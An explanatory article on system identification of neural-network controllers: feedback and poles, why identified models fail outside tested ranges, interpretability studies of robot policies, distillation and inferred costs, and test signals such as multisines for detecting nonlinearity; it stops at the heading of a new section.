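# System identification of learned controllers that cannot be read in concepts

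## What is system identification, and why apply it to a learned controller?

System identification is the practice of building a mathematical model of a dynamic system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. A dynamic system is anything whose present behaviour depends on its past, such as a furnace, an aircraft or a walking robot. According to Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification*, the engineer Lotfi Zadeh coined the term in 1956. Control engineers have since used the methods mainly to model the machines they wanted to control.

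The same methods work on the controller itself. Many controllers are now neural networks that were trained rather than written by hand, and in some of them researchers have found no internal parts that correspond to concepts a person can name. Engineers can still feed such a network signals, record its responses and fit equations to them. It is harder to establish how far to trust those equations, because a model that predicts the responses very well on average can still be useless for guaranteeing how the network will behave.

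### Controllers, plants and feedback

A controller is the rule that turns observations into actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, call it a policy. The plant is the physical or simulated system the controller acts on. In a heated house, the thermostat is the controller, and the heater and rooms are the plant.

The thermostat switches the heater in response to the temperature, which the heater then changes. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) call this arrangement, in which connected systems influence each other, feedback. The system is a closed loop when the connections form a cycle, and an open loop when the cycle is cut. They warn that simple cause-and-effect reasoning about feedback becomes circular, so we have to analyse the system as a whole. For example, a good thermostat turns the heat off a little before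 the room reaches the set temperature, because the heater and the sensor lag. Heating until the room is warm enough looks more correct on paper but makes the temperature swing.

The state of a system is the set of variables that summarise its past well enough to predict its future. If we ignore the effects of air, a ball's position and velocity are enough to predict its flight.

Three more terms come from linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output and the responses to separate inputs add up. A slow thermometer illustrates all three. Its reading y closes the gap to the true temperature u at a rate of one tenth of the gap per second, so dy/dt = (u − y)/10. Its frequency response is how much it shrinks and delays a sine wave at each frequency. If the temperature oscillates once every 63 seconds, the reading oscillates with 71% of the true amplitude, about 8 seconds late.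 If the temperature oscillates once every 6.3 seconds, the reading shows only a tenth of the amplitude. The transfer function gives the response at every frequency in one formula, here 1/(10s + 1), where s stands for the rate at which a signal grows or oscillates. FBSwiki's *Transfer Functions*, a companion page to Åström and Murray's textbook, explains that engineers can find the transfer function experimentally by measuring the frequency response and fitting a formula to it.

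A pole is a value of s at which the denominator of that formula is zero. The thermometer has a pole at −0.1, so its error after a sudden change dies away as e^(−0.1t). If a pole has a positive real part, a disturbance grows by itself. A broomstick balanced on a palm has such a pole at √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length, so short sticks fall faster than long ones. Stein (2003) compares flying the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, to this balancing task. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick, because its unstable pole reached about +6 per second in some flight conditions, so a small pitching error doubled roughly every 0.12 seconds.

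### The identification cycle

Suppose nobody knew the thermometer's equation. To find it, an engineer would first choose an excitation, a test input that produces an informative response, such as moving the thermometer from cold water to hot. The engineer would record the water temperature and the thermometer's reading over time, then choose a model class, such as all first-order lags with an unknown time constant. Fitting means picking the member of that class that best matches the record, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors between measured and modelled output. Here the fit would give a time constant of 10 seconds.

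The last step is to validate the model on data that wasn't used to fit it. Ljung advises against being too impressed by a good fit to the original data when the model class is flexible, since a flexible enough class fits almost anything. Under a standard approximation, Akaike's final prediction error, a model with d adjustable parameters fitted to N data points has an expected squared error on fresh data of about (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N) times its error on the fitted data. With 50 parameters and 200 points, the error on fresh data is about 1.67 times as large. If the model fails validation, the engineer changes the experiment, the model class or the measure of fit and tries again, which is why textbooks draw the process as a loop.

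No step in this cycle aims to provide a guarantee. Ljung sums up the trade-off between simple and flexible models by writing, "We should thus not strive for the truth, but for reasonable approximations." Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, call validation "rather subjective and pragmatic". The engineer checks whether the model does its job on data that cover the intended use, which is a sensible standard for tuning a furnace.

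This standard is weaker when the system is nonlinear, as neural controllers are. Schoukens and Ljung observe that a few points determine a plane, but a curved surface can take any shape outside the region that has been sampled. They advise against extrapolation "at all cost" unless physical insight shows what shape the surface has. Their article includes a fighter aircraft wing whose twisting resonance changed frequency when engineers shook it harder, because of friction and gaps in the bolted joint between the wing and a missile. A linear model fitted under gentle shaking would have predicted the wrong resonance frequency under stronger shaking. Schoukens and Ljung add that theory provides no reliable error bounds for a linear model of a nonlinear system, so engineers have to estimate the spread by repeating the experiment with different signals of the relevant kind.

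They also distinguish prediction models from simulation models, which matters a good deal for controllers. A prediction model computes the next output from past inputs and past measured outputs, so the measurements keep correcting it. A simulation model uses only the inputs, so nothing corrects its accumulated errors. With fast enough sampling, even a crude linear model often predicts one step ahead very well because little changes between samples, but the same model can fail completely as a simulation.

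### What to identify, and with what access

"Identifying a learned controller" can refer to several tasks. The narrowest is to model the controller alone, from observation to action. *Bridging Model-based Safety and Model-free Reinforcement Learning through System Identification* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) describes a walking policy for Cassie, a robot that is a life-size pair of legs. The policy's network has two layers of 512 units each. It takes in a reference motion, the robot's current state and four time steps of past states and actions, and it outputs ten desired motor positions. The connections between the two layers alone have 262,144 weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model of this controller would predict the desired motor positions for a given observation, but not whether the robot then stays upright.

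Li and colleagues instead modeled the whole closed loop, from command to response. Although the robot, Cassie, has 20 degrees of freedom, they treated robot and network together as one system with four inputs (commanded forward speed, sideways speed, walking height and turning rate) and four outputs (the measured values of the same quantities). The model doesn't use the network's weights. They wanted to know where the policy's robustness came from and whether its stability could be formally assessed, and they considered rigorous analysis of nonlinear systems under such policies an unsolved problem. A small explicit model of the loop would at least let them apply standard safety methods. However, the model describes only one pairing of robot and network, so its equations may no longer apply if the robot carries a heavy pack.

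The plant is the remaining candidate for identification, and the traditional one. An unstable plant run without a controller fails before it yields useful data, and *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives this as the reason to learn plant models while a controller is running. The method in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) adds a user-designed test signal to the running loop and searches only among plant models that the known controller would stabilise. The controller also reacts to disturbances, so its actions are correlated with them, and a network trained carelessly on closed-loop records can model the disturbances as part of the plant. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) calls this error closed-loop identification bias.

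What an outsider can learn also depends on their access to the controller. Someone with passive logs can study only records of normal operation and had no control over the inputs. Query access lets a tester choose the controller's inputs and see its outputs, including in situations that normal operation avoids. With access to the weights, a tester can also compute what the network does across a whole range of inputs without running each case. None of these kinds of access includes a description of the plant, so even a company that owns its network may know only roughly what the floor its robot will walk on is like.

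Developers can also be in this position. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the robotics company trained a single network on thousands of simulated humanoids, each with different physical parameters, and then ran it on real robots without further tuning. The engineers chose the reward, the simulator and the range of terrains, trips and shoves, but they too have to discover by measurement the rule the network learned.

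### Describing, bounding and certifying

A person who fits a model to a controller may want one of three things, which differ greatly in strength: a description, a bound or a certificate. A description reproduces the controller's typical behaviour, with error measured on a set of tests, and it can still be good despite a few large errors if the average error is low. A bound gives a limit that no case in a stated set exceeds, under stated assumptions, so a single exception refutes it. An example is "the body never leans more than ten degrees while commanded speed stays below one metre per second". A certificate is a proof of such a property that someone else can check. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) attributes the difficulty of guaranteeing stability to the fact that networks train on finitely many samples, while stability has to hold at every point of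 the region where the system operates.

A small example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose a plant has a single state x that drifts away from zero by itself, dx/dt = x + u, and a controller pushes back twice as hard, u = −2x. The motor limits the push to between −1 and 1. A tester who knows none of this starts the loop from points within 0.4 of zero. The push never reaches its limit in that range, so the loop obeys dx/dt = x − 2x = −x, and the tester identifies a stable pole at −1. Every new run from the same range agrees perfectly with this model.

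When |x| exceeds 0.5, the motor pushes at full strength, and the equation becomes dx/dt = x − 1 for positive x and dx/dt = x + 1 for negative x. Between 0.5 and 1, the push is stronger than the drift, so x returns to zero, though more slowly than the model predicts. At 1 the two cancel. Beyond 1 the drift is stronger, and a trajectory starting at x₀ grows without limit as 1 + (x₀ − 1)eᵗ.

| Starting x | True x at t = 3 | Model at t = 3 | True x at t = 6 | Model at t = 6 |
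|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| 1.01 | 1.20 | 0.050 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.055 | 41 | 0.003 |

The trajectories starting at 0.99 and 1.01 still look much alike at t = 3, so a short test could miss the difference between recovery and runaway. A one-step prediction test would be even more likely to miss it. If the tester samples every 0.01 time units, then from x = 1.1 the true next value is 1.101 and the model predicts 1.089. The error is only about one per cent, so a report might describe the model as "99% accurate" even though the system is already running away.

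Changing the gain of −2 would not let the controller recover from more starting points. *Ball on a Beam* (Aoustin and Formal'skii, 2010) treats the general case dy/dt = λy + du, with λ positive and the control u no larger than u₀ in magnitude. No controller can recover from a point outside the range |y| < |d|u₀/λ. With the numbers above, that range is |x| < 1, and the clipped controller already recovers from every point in it. The paper's own system is a ball on a tilting beam with a 19-volt motor. In simulations that started with everything at rest and the beam level, its controller brought the ball back from any distance under 6.8 centimetres and from none beyond it. *Feedback stabilization of some fourth-order nonlinear parabolic equations with saturated controls* (2025) notes that in systems with more states, clipping, which engineers call saturation, can also create new resting points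 and diverging paths in a loop whose linear equations are stable.

The same problem occurs in full-size aircraft, where control surfaces are limited in how fast they can move as well as how far. Stein shows simulations of an X-29 controller with such rate limits. The simulated aircraft responded linearly to small commands, but larger ones drove the control to its maximum rate, and a very slight further increase made the aircraft diverge. The Swedish Gripen fighter, also unstable without its controller, crashed on landing during an early test flight in February 1989. Press reports at the time blamed control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces hit their rate limits, though the official conclusions were not yet out when Stein described the crash.

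With query access, the tester of the toy system could have fed the controller x = 2 and received −1 instead of the −4 that the linear rule gives, which would have exposed the limit. Logs of normal running would not have been enough. If u = −2x holds throughout, they fit a plant that is stable by itself and ignores the controller as well as they fit the true one. To work out from the limit which states are dangerous, the tester would also need the plant's equation. For any x above 1 and any push no stronger than 1, dx/dt is at least x − 1, which is positive, so x keeps growing. This argument uses only the size of the controller's largest push, so it would also hold for a neural network of any complexity with the same limit.

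The quantity x² provides a certificate for the safe region, |x| < 1. It is zero only at rest, and its rate of change is 2x·dx/dt, which equals −2x² when |x| is at most 0.5 and 2|x|(|x| − 1) when |x| is between 0.5 and 1. Both expressions are negative everywhere in the region except at zero, so x² shrinks along every path that starts in the region, and every such path converges to zero. Engineers call a quantity with this property a Lyapunov function, and anyone can check the algebra without running a test.

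The proof applies to the real plant only if the plant's equation is accurate, and in practice that equation usually comes from identification too. If the true drift were 1.2x where the fitted model had x, small tests would still show a stable loop, but the loop could not recover from a state beyond 0.83. The proof for |x| < 1 would then hold for the fitted model but not for the real plant. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* describes earlier work that accounts for this mismatch with error bounds based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a system's output can change as its input changes. These bounds limit how far the real plant can differ from the fitted one between the sampled points, and the proof then has to hold for every plant within that margin.

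## Are there learned controllers that cannot be read in concepts?

In conceptual interpretation, an engineer tries to work out what a controller does by examining its network. If this always worked, fitting equations to the controller's responses would matter much less. Whether it fails for some controllers is an empirical question, which researchers have so far studied mostly in very small and very large networks.

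### How feature-level interpretation works

A neural network computes its output through layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights set in training, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. Researchers look for features, which are units or directions (fixed weighted mixes of units) whose activation tracks something a person can name, such as forward speed.

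*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways to interpret a network. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. In concept-based work, they start with a list of concepts and look for parts that match, often using a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the concept from the activations. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each pattern of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a candidate feature.

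A match shows only correlation, because a unit can track a quantity without affecting the network's behaviour, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without driving the car. So researchers also overwrite the unit's activation and check whether behaviour changes as they would expect from the unit's name. Sharkey and colleagues set a higher standard for understanding. They say someone should be able to use knowledge of the mechanism to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

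A motor controller may have few features with everyday names. Suppose it computes u = −2x − 3v from a position x and a velocity v. One network could have a unit for x and a unit for v, and combine them with weights −2 and −3. Another could have units for x + v and x − v, and combine them with weights −2.5 and 0.5. Both compute the same function, so training that rewards only the output scores them equally, even though only the first has units that are easy to name. A smaller network could have a single unit equal to 2x + 3v, which determines the controller's output but has no everyday name. With two inputs, we can still describe this unit as a weighted sum of position and velocity. With thirty joint angles and speeds passed through two nonlinear layers, the description could be nearly as long as the list of weights. Control theorists can use matrices called Gramians to rank hidden directions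 by their influence on the output, but this doesn't give us names for those directions.

Saying that a controller cannot be read in concepts could mean that it contains none, that it contains some nobody has found, or that people have found them but still can't predict what the controller will do. A failed search can't establish that a network contains no concepts, because a better search might find them. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives an example from image recognition. Researchers could at first interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of them are easy to interpret. The essay covers image and language models, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true of controllers.

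### Concepts in small control networks

Some researchers design controllers to be readable. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) borrowed the wiring of the circuit that makes the worm *C. elegans* move in response to a tap. They trained the parameters of this circuit, which has 11 neurons and 28 synapses, to control robots. It balanced a simulated pendulum about as well as a conventional network with the same number of cells, earning a total reward of 1,168 against the network's 1,177. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it scored 2,587 against the network's 1,272.

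The same circuit also parked a real rover. A neuron called AVA was highly active during right turns and another, AVB, during left turns. But Hasani and colleagues assigned these roles by correlating activity over the parking run, and did not silence AVA to test whether the rover could still turn right. They had also partly built in AVA's role by connecting it to the motor neurons for turning right and moving forward. The neurons are harder to interpret in HalfCheetah. The circuit has only four sensory neurons, so they added a layer that reduced 17 observations to two numbers. Every neuron after that layer depends on these two mixtures of observations, which don't correspond to named quantities.

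Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure readability in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. They trained small networks of six designs to balance a pendulum, make the simulated HalfCheetah robot run, and steer a simulated car from camera images. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the robot's state using threshold rules, and treated each path through the tree as a candidate behaviour. Their most informative score, the mutual information gap, compares how much information the best neuron carries about a behaviour with how much the second-best carries. It is near 1 if only one neuron carries the information and near 0 if two neurons carry it equally.

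| Task | Worm-inspired design | Other five designs |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.37 | 0.23–0.31 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.22 | 0.15–0.19 |
| Driving | 0.39 | 0.14–0.20 |

The worm-inspired design scored highest each time, but its scores are still far below 1. In its HalfCheetah network, one neuron followed the phases of the gait and another peaked when the runner was about to trip or flip forward. So at least some locomotion controllers have parts that track things we can name.

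However, the method can't show that a neuron is unreadable in concepts, because a decision tree fitted to any neuron returns some set of rules in whichever state variables the researchers chose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these variables may not be expressive enough to capture what the policy learned. They also didn't intervene on the neurons, so we don't know whether the gait neuron helps to produce the gait.

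We have stronger reason to expect a concept when the task can't be done without it. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another and so carry memory, to push a mass to a target. The network had 100 units and received only the mass's position. Early in training, it pushed back in proportion to position. In a linear version of the problem, the closed loop then has eigenvalues 1 ± √σ, where σ is the overlap between the network's input and output weights. Eigenvalues are the factors by which the loop's natural motions grow or shrink at each step. When σ = −0.04, they are 1 ± 0.2i, with magnitude 1.02, so the mass swings about 2% wider every step. Any other non-zero σ also gives an eigenvalue with magnitude above 1.

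Pushing back on position alone therefore never stabilises this loop. It became stable only when the recurrent weights changed so that the network could infer velocity from past positions. This suggests looking for concepts in other controllers among the variables that the task requires but the sensors don't supply. A policy that receives joint velocities directly doesn't need to learn to infer them. Ger and Barak also found that the network's own eigenvalues were not enough to explain how learning progressed, and that they had to track the eigenvalues of the combined system of network and mass. Even a complete reading of the network would therefore miss part of the explanation of how it learned.

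### Robot models that start from language

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers usually start with a model trained on text and images and train it further on robot data, so the network contains human concepts before it moves a robot.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) checked whether these concepts survive robot training. For each neuron they examined, they listed the words its output most favours. In the model π0, they sampled ten neurons per layer and counted a neuron as patterned if at least four of its top 30 words had something in common. They found patterned neurons at similar rates before and after robot training. The training had repurposed less than 25% of the neurons for predicting actions.

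They then intervened on another model, OpenVLA, in simulation. They picked groups of neurons associated with "fast" or "slow", forced them on, and ran ten tasks ten times in each configuration. With the "fast" groups on, the end of the robot's arm moved 27.7% further on average. Effect sizes ranged from about −0.09 (practically nothing) to 1.42 (large). This is causal evidence that a robot policy can contain working concepts. But the concepts came from language, so we can infer little from this about a policy trained from scratch on joint angles.

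Finding a controller's concepts may not help much in predicting what it does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could decode grounding, the link between an instruction and the scene, with over 99% success in models that still had a fault later, in the pathway that produces actions. Checking only the grounding would have missed that fault. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a related finding by Grant and colleagues. In five vision-language-action models, averaging the activations over all input positions destroyed information critical for action, even though the averaged version scored well on reconstruction. A feature dictionary can therefore look accurate but omit information the robot needs to act.

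The number of concepts found also depends on how researchers search for them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder yields many general features if researchers fit it to each input position separately, name features by a fixed rule and keep only the names that still hold on new episodes. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes another study in which researchers had to separate features for reusable movements from features that reflected memorisation of a single training episode. A feature count is hard to interpret without such checks.

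Two of the best-known interpretability groups now have less ambitious goals. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Some newer tools don't search for features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a language model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Both start as copies of the language model under study, so the method doesn't apply directly to a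 network that outputs only motor positions and can't produce text.

Several of these studies show controllers that contain some concepts, and none shows a controller that contains no concepts. However, they cover only small networks and models descended from language models. Cassie's walking policy, with two layers of 512 units, falls between the two. None of the studies offers a set of named parts that predicts a controller's behaviour on arbitrary inputs, so there is reason to measure behaviour from outside even if a controller contains concepts.

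### Distilling the network into a readable policy

Researchers can also train a simpler policy to imitate the network instead of reading the network itself, which is called distillation. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) distilled trained experts into linear policies, which score each possible action by a weighted sum of the observations, so a person can read the weights directly. The method puts extra emphasis on choices that matter for future reward, whereas ordinary imitation treats every disagreement with the expert alike.

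They tested it on a pendulum with 100 possible actions, using 3, 5 or 10 recorded runs of the expert. The linear policy came close to the expert's return, and the extra emphasis raised the mean return and reduced its spread. The linear policy also did about as well as the expert at driving an underpowered car out of a valley. In a financial trading task, where the expert was a set of decision-tree models, the linear policy revealed a simple rule of buying when the volume of buy orders at the first level of the order book exceeds the volume of sell orders, and selling short when it is smaller. The rule was profitable without transaction costs.

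Dispoto and colleagues measured fidelity by return rather than by how often the two policies chose the same action. In their pendulum task, they deliberately made different actions have the same effect, so two policies could earn identical returns while often choosing different actions. Equal return is good enough for someone who wants a simpler controller to deploy, but it is much weaker evidence of what the original network will do.

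Their method rests on a theorem that limits how much worse the linear policy can perform than the expert, but the limit is very loose. It subtracts a penalty of γ/(2(1−γ)³) times the square of the largest difference between the two policies in any state, where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier is 495,000, while the return can't exceed 100. The theorem guarantees nothing unless the policies' action probabilities differ by less than about 0.014 in total in every state, and the algorithm compares them only in states from the expert's recorded runs.

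Close imitation can also coincide with bad control. Ger and Barak trained a network to copy a teacher's outputs on random inputs, without connecting it to the mass. Its control error fell, rose to a sharp peak, and then fell again. Over the whole of training, the imitation error fell about tenfold and the control error about ten-thousandfold, so a small difference in imitation error could mean a large difference in control error. A more basic obstacle for most robots is that the method of Dispoto and colleagues handles only a finite list of actions, while motor commands are continuous.

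### Inferring what the controller seems to minimise

A controller can also be summarised by a goal. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, record a controller's behaviour near one operating point, use a linear model of the plant there, and search for the cost function that would make the behaviour optimal. The function has the form xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrix Q weights deviation from the target and R weights control effort. Multiplying Q and R by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal behaviour, which is one reason inferred cost functions need not be unique.

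The method was tested on model predictive controllers, which repeatedly plan a few steps ahead by minimising a known cost, so the inferred weights could be compared with the true ones. In the first example, the true weights on the two state variables were 0.3 and 0.1. The inferred weights were 0.265 and 0.112 when the controller planned ten steps ahead, but 0.014 and 0.041 when it planned only five, which reverses their order of importance. Yet an optimal linear controller with these incorrect weights matched the recorded behaviour better than one with the true weights. The inferred cost therefore described the behaviour well, even though it was a poor guide to the goal that the designers had programmed.

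The second example was a pendulum whose controller had weights of 1,000 on angle and 100 on angular speed, with an effort weight of 1. Near upright, the method inferred weights of 11.7 and 28.3, plus a cross term of 18.2. These factor almost exactly into a single square, (3.42θ + 5.32ω)², where θ is the angle and ω the angular speed. This cost is zero whenever the pendulum is returning to upright at 0.64θ per second, so minimizing it favors a smooth return with a time constant of about 1.6 seconds. The explanation is readable after some algebra, and it concerns one mixture of two variables, like the unit 2x + 3v above.

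The explanation is also local. With the pendulum held horizontal, the same controller yielded weights of 12.9 and 19.2 with a cross term of 12.4, which no longer reduce to one square. Porcari and colleagues didn't test any neural networks. A walking robot would be harder than either of their examples because its dynamics change each time a foot lands, so the method would need a new linear model for each phase of the stride.

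## Which test inputs reveal how a controller behaves?

An equation, a readable imitation or an inferred cost function can only reflect the inputs used to test the controller. Those inputs therefore have to be varied enough to determine every parameter, and large enough to match the conditions in which the controller will be used.

### Persistent excitation

Suppose a controller's action u depends on its last three observations, u(t) = a₁x(t−1) + a₂x(t−2) + a₃x(t−3), and a tester wants to find the three coefficients. The tester feeds it a sine wave that repeats every six samples, with values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. Each value equals the previous value minus the one before that, so a controller that computes u(t) = x(t−1) and one that computes u(t) = x(t−2) − x(t−3) give identical outputs throughout the test. But if the tester holds x at 1, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

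The sine wave fails because it supplies only two numbers, the size of the response and its delay, but the model has three parameters. A second sine at another frequency would supply two more. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it can determine every parameter of the chosen model. To check this for the example, we can form a 3 × 3 matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the long-run average of x(t−i)x(t−j). The input is persistently exciting if no eigenvalue of this matrix is zero, meaning no weighted sum of the three past observations is always zero. For the sine wave, x(t−1) − x(t−2) + x(t−3) is always zero.

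If the tester only has to pick the true system from a finite list, the input needs to excite only the parts of the system where the candidates differ, as *High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) shows for linear systems. If it doesn't, some wrong candidate fits the data as well as the true one.

The input must also keep exciting the system for as long as the data is collected. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (Nar and Sastry, 2019) describes a system x(t+1) = θx(t) + u(t), with θ between 0 and 1, and an estimator that adjusts its guess of θ until its simulated x matches the real one. If the real and simulated x both decay to zero, the error between them vanishes even if the guess is wrong. Logs of a good controller tend to have this problem because the controller keeps the system near its target. A small fitting error on a log with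 so little movement is weak evidence that the estimated parameters are right.

Whether an input is persistently exciting also depends on the model class. An input can determine all three coefficients above and still be too small to show that the controller's output has a limit.

### Steps, ramps, chirps, noise and multisines

A step, a sudden change from one constant value to another, shows how long the response takes to begin, how fast it grows and where it settles. Most of a step's power is at low frequencies, so noise easily hides the fast part of the response. A ramp rises slowly through the whole range and traces the steady-state relation between input and output. If a tester ramped x from 0 to 2 in the clipped controller from the earlier example (u = −2x, limited to between −1 and 1), the output would fall to −1 at x = 0.5 and stay there. A slow ramp would reveal this limit but almost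 nothing about how the controller reacts to fast changes.

A chirp is a sine wave whose frequency rises during the test. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon, 2016) describes a chirp test on an F-16's wing that swept from 2 to 15 Hz at 0.05 Hz per second, which takes a little over four minutes. A faster sweep would have left less time for each resonance to build up. The response was lopsided around the resonance near 7 Hz, a strong sign of nonlinearity.

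Random noise covers many frequencies at once, but any finite stretch of it has very little power at some of them by chance, sometimes a hundredth of the intended amount. Measurements at those frequencies are unreliable. To keep this loss to about 1 dB (roughly 10% in amplitude) with 95% probability, a tester has to average at least 64 records.

A multisine is a sum of sine waves whose frequencies and strengths the tester chooses, so it doesn't have the gaps in frequency that noise has. Schoukens and colleagues compared the two on a hair dryer, giving each signal the same total measuring time. A multisine containing only odd multiples of its base frequency reduced the standard deviation of the measured frequency response almost tenfold compared with noise. Noise would have needed about a hundred times as long to reach the same precision. The dryer was set up to have a strong nonlinearity of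 the kind that odd multiples avoid, so the improvement will often be smaller.

### Finding nonlinearity at the silent frequencies

A linear system that receives a sine wave eventually returns a sine wave of the same frequency. A nonlinear system can move power to other frequencies. If u = x³ and x = cos θ, then

cos³θ = (3/4)cos θ + (1/4)cos 3θ.

The second term has three times the input's frequency. The input has no power there, so the tester can see this part of the distortion directly. The first term has the same frequency as the input, so it blends with any linear response. Output power at frequencies absent from the input therefore shows part of a distortion that also affects the input's own frequencies.

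A tester can distinguish even from odd nonlinearities by using an input made of several sines whose frequencies are all odd multiples of one base frequency. An even nonlinearity, such as x², responds identically to x and −x, while an odd one, such as x³ or a symmetric limit, reverses the sign of its output when the input changes sign. Squaring the input produces sums and differences of two input frequencies, which are always even multiples of the base frequency, and cubing it produces sums and differences of three, which are always odd multiples.

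The full method, as Schoukens and colleagues describe it, goes as follows:

1. Choose a period T, which makes the available frequencies multiples of 1/T. A ten-second period gives multiples of 0.1 Hz.
2. Use only odd multiples, and drop one at random from each small group. For example, excite 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 Hz but leave 0.5 Hz silent.
3. Give each sine a random phase, and scale the sum to the size of signal expected in use.
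4. Play the same period repeatedly. Wait for the response to settle, then record at least two periods.
5. Compute the spectrum of each recorded period and average the spectra. Noise changes from one period to the next while nonlinear distortion repeats exactly, so the differences between periods measure the noise.
6. Look for power above the noise at the silent frequencies. Power at even multiples comes from even nonlinearities, and power at silent odd multiples comes from odd ones.
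7. Repeat with new random phases, then at other amplitudes.

A tester with no prior knowledge should record two periods for each set of phases and use as many sets as time allows. In the clipped controller, a large enough signal would produce power at 0.5 Hz but none at 0.2 or 0.4 Hz. If the motor could push harder in one direction than the other, power would also appear at the even multiples.

The method only works if a repeating input eventually produces a response that repeats with the same period, which rules out chaotic systems. If a learned policy picks its actions partly at random, the randomness will look like measurement noise. A walking robot's stepping rhythm could put power at the silent frequencies even if the robot responded linearly to the test signal, so the tester would also need a recording of the robot walking without that signal.

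### How distortion grows with the input

Schoukens and colleagues applied the method to an electronic circuit that mimics a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. At the lowest input level, the distortion was 30 dB below the linear response, or about 3% of its amplitude. At the highest level, it was as large as the linear response. Schoukens and Ljung reported distortion of about 10% for small inputs, but also found that it dominated at high levels. We would expect a cubic term to produce this kind of growth. Doubling x doubles the linear term but multiplies x³ by eight, so the ratio of the cubic term to the linear term quadruples.

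Some systems are noticeably nonlinear even in gentle tests. In a diesel engine's air system, the distortion was about a tenth of the linear response, although the test signals' amplitude was only 0.7% of the actuators' maximum position. Schoukens and colleagues conclude that an engineer could still design a linear controller for this engine while allowing for model errors of up to 10%.

A test that finds no nonlinearity applies only to the amplitude tested. The clipped controller, for example, produces no output at the frequencies left out of the input as long as x stays within 0.5.

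### The best linear approximation

If the distortion is small, an engineer may keep a linear model. The best linear approximation is the linear model with the smallest mean-square error for a given class of inputs, and it depends heavily on that class. For a controller that computes u = x³, the best gain is the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x². If all inputs have an average power of 1, the gain is 3 for Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, 1.8 for noise spread evenly over a range, and 1.5 for a sine wave. Gaussian noise gives the largest gain because it occasionally reaches very large values, which cubing magnifies, whereas a sine wave spends much of its time near its peaks and never exceeds them.

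The choice of input can make a system without memory appear to have it. For example, the output x³ depends only on the present input x. But when the input was uniformly distributed noise passed through a short filter, the system's best linear approximation varied with frequency, as if the output depended on past inputs. With filtered Gaussian noise, the approximation was constant, as it should be for a system without memory. A tester who used filtered uniform noise on a neural controller could wrongly conclude that the network had memory.

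Linear fits can also miss a strong response. For zero-mean Gaussian inputs, only odd nonlinearities contribute to the best linear approximation. If a robot brakes whenever it tilts far enough to either side, its best linear gain from tilt to braking is zero. The fit would make braking look unrelated to tilt, although the output at the even silent frequencies would show the response clearly.

The part of the output that the linear model misses looks like random noise. It is uncorrelated with the input but still depends on it, which makes the usual error margins too narrow. When Schoukens and colleagues fitted a linear model to each of ten records from the spring-like circuit, the models' frequency responses varied about 1.6 times as much as standard theory predicted. In the worst case they analysed, a system that computes xⁿ from Gaussian white noise, the variance of the fitted gain is 2n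 + 1 times what the theory predicts, or seven times for a cube. Averaging more records reduces this scatter, but the gain still describes only the system's response to the kind of input used. The linear model of the circuit was reasonable at the input level used to fit it, but its errors became very large above that level.

### Describing functions

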